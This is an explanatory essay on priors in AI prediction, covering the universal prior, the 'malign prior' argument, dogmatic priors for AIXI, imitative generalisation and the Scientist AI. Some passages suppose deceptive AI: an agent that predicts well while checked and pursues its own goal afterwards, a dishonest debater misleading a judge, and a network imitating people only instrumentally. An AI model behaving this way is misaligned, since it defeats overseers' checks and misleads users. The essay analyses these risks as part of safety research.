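### A prior over all programs

The idealised predictor uses the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Imagine feeding random bits to a computer U as its program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x:

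$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum leaves out any program that extends another one in the sum. A 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

The prior is "universal" because it gives some weight to every computable way of predicting. If a predictor μ has weight w, then M(x) is at least wμ(x) for every sequence x, and therefore

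$$\log_2 \frac{1}{M(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

The left side measures, in bits, how much worse the universal prior predicts than μ. Sterkenburg stresses that the bound on the right is a constant. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the universal prior loses at most 100 bits more than μ, whether it makes a thousand predictions or a billion. Changing the programming language changes the weights but keeps them all above zero, so people often say that the choice of language stops mattering given enough data.

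A 100-bit loss is large when data are limited. A predictor that gives every binary label a probability of 50% loses exactly 100 bits over 100 labels relative to one that is always certain and right. The guarantee therefore allows a universal prior to learn nothing from the first 100 labels. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way over sequences of any fixed length.

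The limit also doesn't specify when the loss occurs. Suppose two programs agree on every training label but disagree about a new kind of question. The program that is right about the new questions has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the wrong one has weight 2⁻⁹⁰. The odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong program however long training lasts. This is consistent with the guarantee, which still allows the universal prior to lose up to 100 bits when the new questions arrive.

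No real computer can use the universal prior, for a reason Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. The sequence has a computable pattern, but the predictor's log loss is at least one bit at every step. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable pattern.

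*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defences of the universal prior conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on the programming language by saying that different versions converge, and they offer computable approximations because the prior itself is not computable. But these approximations lose the guarantee of convergence, so the second defence undermines the first.

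### A predictor inside the prior

Christiano argues that a random program is a poor prior even in a reasonable programming language. He illustrates the problem with a wasteful language in which programmers must write each character ten times. Suppose the best explanation of some data takes 1,000 bits in an ordinary language, and an interpreter for that language takes 200. In the wasteful language, writing the explanation directly takes 10,000 bits. Writing the interpreter first takes 2,000 bits, and the explanation can then be written in the ordinary language for 1,000 more. The program with the interpreter is 7,000 bits shorter, so it dominates the prediction.

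An intelligent agent could do the same job as the interpreter. With enough time to think, it could work out a better prior than "draw a random program". For example, it could consider only worlds that contain somebody who needs to make predictions, which rules out nearly all programs. If describing the agent takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the universal prior's predictions will come mostly from the agent.

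This agent need not care about prediction itself. Many of the goals that are easy to describe would give an agent a reason to predict well for as long as people check its answers and rely on them. Its predictions would match those of the true explanation throughout training, and afterwards it would give answers that served its own goal. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument at length, and "malign" has become the usual word for a prior with this problem.

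Nobody has turned the argument into a proof, which is one objection to it. A reader commenting on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* predicts that an attempt to formalise it would fail at one of several steps. The reader adds that a real machine could use only an approximation to the universal prior, and the argument might not apply to that approximation. The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so a program that simulates a civilisation of careful reasoners is penalised only for the length of the code that starts the simulation. An ordinary network has to make each prediction with a fixed amount of computation. Networks with random weights do favour simple functions, but the experiments that showed this used functions far simpler than an agent.

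Another objection is that the prior would contain many agents with different goals, who would push predictions in different directions. Some might want the predictions to be accurate. A common reply is that agents would concentrate on the few predictions that people use for important decisions, where a small change would benefit them most. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

Others accept more of the argument. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, has many reservations but gives it some credence because the universal prior ignores the obvious fact that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that a more general argument raises the same concern without the universal prior. If so, proving that no real machine can use the universal prior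 would not remove the concern.

Christiano argues that a bad prior may harm some systems more than others, because a system that serves people has to answer difficult questions about what they would want, while a system with a simple goal may never need to. He is replying to another possible objection, that if networks have a bad prior, everyone has to live with it, including anyone who builds a dangerous system. He concedes that it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice. The dispute has mostly taken place in online essays. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a catalogue last edited in February 2026, lists contributions from 2018 to 2025.

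### An agent that never collects the evidence

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a result about how badly a universal prior can go wrong when the learner also acts. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

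Their construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ, and any computable policy π, however foolish. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. The new prior is still universal, because it gives some weight to every environment in ξ.

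ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is 99% if ε = 0.01. Departing from π yields no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099. Under this prior, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic, the agent will never depart from π if following it has an expected value above 0.01.

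In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets only every third bit right. The agent earns an average of 1/3 per bit, although random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cared only about its next reward would ignore the threat and choose the more probable bit. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

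Unlike a network trained on photographs of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, this agent could obtain the evidence that would correct it. Departing from π once would show whether ν is real, but the prior leads the agent to expect disaster from that test. Because the agent learns to predict the results of its own policy, its predictions would not reveal the problem.

A dogmatic prior does not permanently mislead an agent that can always return to any situation it has left and gives enough weight to the distant future. No mistake is permanent for such an agent, so it eventually learns to act optimally. Extra exploration can also help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee long-run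 success means taking actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the environment contains a permanent trap, exploration can lead the agent into it.

Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind their bad priors unnatural and hope that somebody will find a principled way to exclude them. One idea is to require that the suspect language can run an ordinary language using a short translation program. With ε = 0.01, however, the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to do this. One could also require a short translation in the other direction, but then which languages are excluded depends on the choice of reference language. Critics of learned priors likewise argue that learning a prior moves the choice elsewhere.

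### Searching for knowledge that people find plausible

People easily recognise the dogmatic hypothesis as absurd, and Christiano's proposal, "learning the prior", tries to use judgements of that kind. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. In her example, a classifier has to name the breeds of dogs in photographs. Every husky in the labelled training set D stands on snow, but some huskies in a second, unlabelled set D′ stand on grass. The people available to help know what dogs are but can't identify every breed, and they have no guidebook.

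A network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the lower half. Both rules fit D. Barnes expects that a network's own prior would not favour the first rule, but a person's would. Her method searches for a set of written instructions, z, that gives the highest value of

$$\log P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_{(x, y) \in D} \log P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x, z)$$

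The first term is how plausible people find the instructions. The second is how well people predict the training labels when they take the instructions as true. Nobody could rate enough instructions and photographs by hand, so networks learn to imitate people's ratings:

1. People compare the plausibility of different instructions, and one network learns to predict their judgements.
2. People look at a photograph from D together with some instructions and judge how probable each breed is. A second network learns to predict these judgements.
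3. A search uses both networks to find instructions with a high score. As it reaches new kinds of instruction, people rate those too, and the networks train on the new ratings.
4. People receive the best instructions and use them to label a random sample of photographs from D′. A final network learns from these labels and handles the rest of D′.

In the fourth step, a person sees a photograph of a husky on grass, reads that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and judges that the photograph probably shows one. The final network trains on photographs of huskies on grass with the right label, so it never has to extend a rule from snow to grass, because people have already done that. In effect, the method uses human judgement to label the cases that the original data left open.

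The human prior decides between the two sets of instructions only when they fit the training data about equally well. Suppose people find the wolf-like description a million times more plausible than the rule about white pixels, which adds 13.8 to the description's score. But the white-pixel rule is easier to apply. Suppose people using it give each training husky a probability of 95%, compared with 90% for people using the description. Each husky photograph then adds 0.054 to the white-pixel rule's score. With 100 such photographs, the description still wins by 8.4. With 300, the white-pixel rule wins by 2.4, so a true explanation can lose to a false one that people find easier to use.

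### One answer or a full posterior

The method as described finds a single best z, so it resembles a MAP solution. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Christiano wanted z to represent a full posterior, but that the concrete descriptions of the method give only the MAP version. The difference matters if two sets of instructions score almost equally but disagree about the husky on grass, because choosing one hides the disagreement.

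One way round this is to make z a probability distribution over hypotheses, for example one that gives a 70% chance that the breed depends on the coat and a 30% chance that it depends on the ears. The search then maximises the same kind of score as Sun and colleagues' function-space method, with people's judgements as the prior. The distribution with the highest score is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Barnes likewise shows that, under a suitable definition of the prior term, the method gives the same result as a correct Bayesian update on all the data. However, people would then have to judge a distribution over explanations, which is harder than judging one explanation.

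### What form the knowledge should take

For difficult problems, z has to contain everything a network could learn from the data, in a form that people can use. Barnes treats this as the central difficulty. Text is the obvious form for z, but a search over long texts has no gradient to follow. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Showing somebody examples of a breed usually works better than describing it, and there may be no usable written instructions for a problem like protein folding.

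Her alternative is a neural network with annotations, such as a note that one unit detects dogs' ears and another detects huskies. People could then leave the details of vision to the network and check only how its parts fit together. But the annotations have the same problem as the original network. A snow detector mislabelled as a husky detector performs just as well on the training photographs as a real husky detector. People would have to notice that it responds to snow without any contribution from ears, tail or fur, and judge the label implausible for that reason.

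Christiano first imagined z as something much larger than a neural network, perhaps a whole library, which another network would present to people in small pieces. About a year later, he came to think instead that z would have to reflect the structure of the network that researchers would otherwise have trained on D, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*. Geoffrey Irving, who has also worked on the proposal, thinks z will probably end up being a network's weights.

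If they are right, imitative generalisation needs much the same tools as interpretability research, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Barnes compares it to Microscope AI, a proposal in which researchers train a network, extract what it has learned, and have people use that knowledge without deploying the network. Imitative generalisation searches directly for knowledge in a form people can understand, and both methods fail if no such form exists.

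### Judging something too large to read

Even if people could use a very large z, they would still have to judge P(z), the probability that everything in z is true. A person can answer one question about a husky by reading only the passages about similar dogs, but judging P(z) would require reading all of z, which nobody can do.

Suppose z contains 1,000 statements and people give each one a probability of 99%. If the statements are independent, the probability that they are all true is about 0.004%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. People therefore have to know how the statements depend on one another, and they can't learn this by judging each statement separately. If one statement is certainly false, the probability that all of them are true is zero.

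*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes Irving's argument against expecting each statement to depend on only a few others. A model that generates text can usually move gradually from one sentence to another, for example from a statement about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes. Neighbouring sentences in the series mean nearly the same thing, while the two at the ends are unrelated. Any statement therefore has many closely related statements, and there is no clear point at which the dependence stops.

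Another hope is that people could judge small groups of statements and calculate the probability of the whole from those judgements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can fail. The following events illustrate the point:

| Three events | Probability of each | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
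| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Somebody who knew only the probabilities of the single events and the pairs could not tell the two cases apart. This matters because the proposal may rely on debate, in which two AI systems argue about z and a person decides who is right. A dishonest debater could cite true facts about every pair to support a false claim about all three. The same trick works with larger groups of statements, so researchers would need to prevent such arguments or show that a simple rebuttal always exists.

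The final network learns to imitate people on a random sample of the new inputs. Another criticism is that good performance on that sample limits the network's average error but doesn't rule out rare failures. Suppose people check N of its answers, and it gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10N. It has about a 90% chance of passing every check. If people then ask it 10N more questions, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster. *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the related concern that a network might imitate people only because doing so serves some other goal. Training it to generalise as people do encourages that behaviour during training but doesn't guarantee that it will continue afterwards.

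Barnes calls imitative generalisation more a research proposal than an algorithm, and said in a 2021 interview that its developers had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work. The husky example still shows what success would look like, and that the method depends on people having a sensible prior. People have one for dogs but may not for proteins or the behaviour of other AI systems.

### Keeping many explanations

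In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. It keeps a posterior over many explanations of the data, under a prior that favours short ones. People influence the system mainly through the language in which it writes its explanations and the data they give it, and they do not have to judge each explanation.

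A preference for short explanations would not necessarily help with the husky. Suppose the rule about white pixels takes 50 bits to state, while describing a husky from scratch takes 10,000. The prior overwhelmingly favours the rule about white pixels. But if the system also has to explain millions of other pictures and texts about dogs, it needs a description of huskies anyway. A rule that refers to that description might take only 30 bits, and the prior would then favour it over the white-pixel rule by about a million to one. A prior for short explanations therefore works better when the system has to explain many kinds of data, provided the other data include cases where the features that coincide in training occur separately.

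The system averages over explanations, so it can also stay uncertain about the husky on grass where a single best set of instructions would not. But its prior closely resembles the universal prior, so Christiano's argument about agents applies to it too, unless the system limits how long its explanations can run or what forms they can take.

A system that only predicts does not choose the data it learns from, so a dogmatic prior cannot trap such a system the way it traps AIXI. But users could recreate the trap by taking only the actions the system predicts to be safe. They would never learn what the other actions would have done, so a mistaken prediction of disaster would stay uncorrected for as long as they trusted the system.
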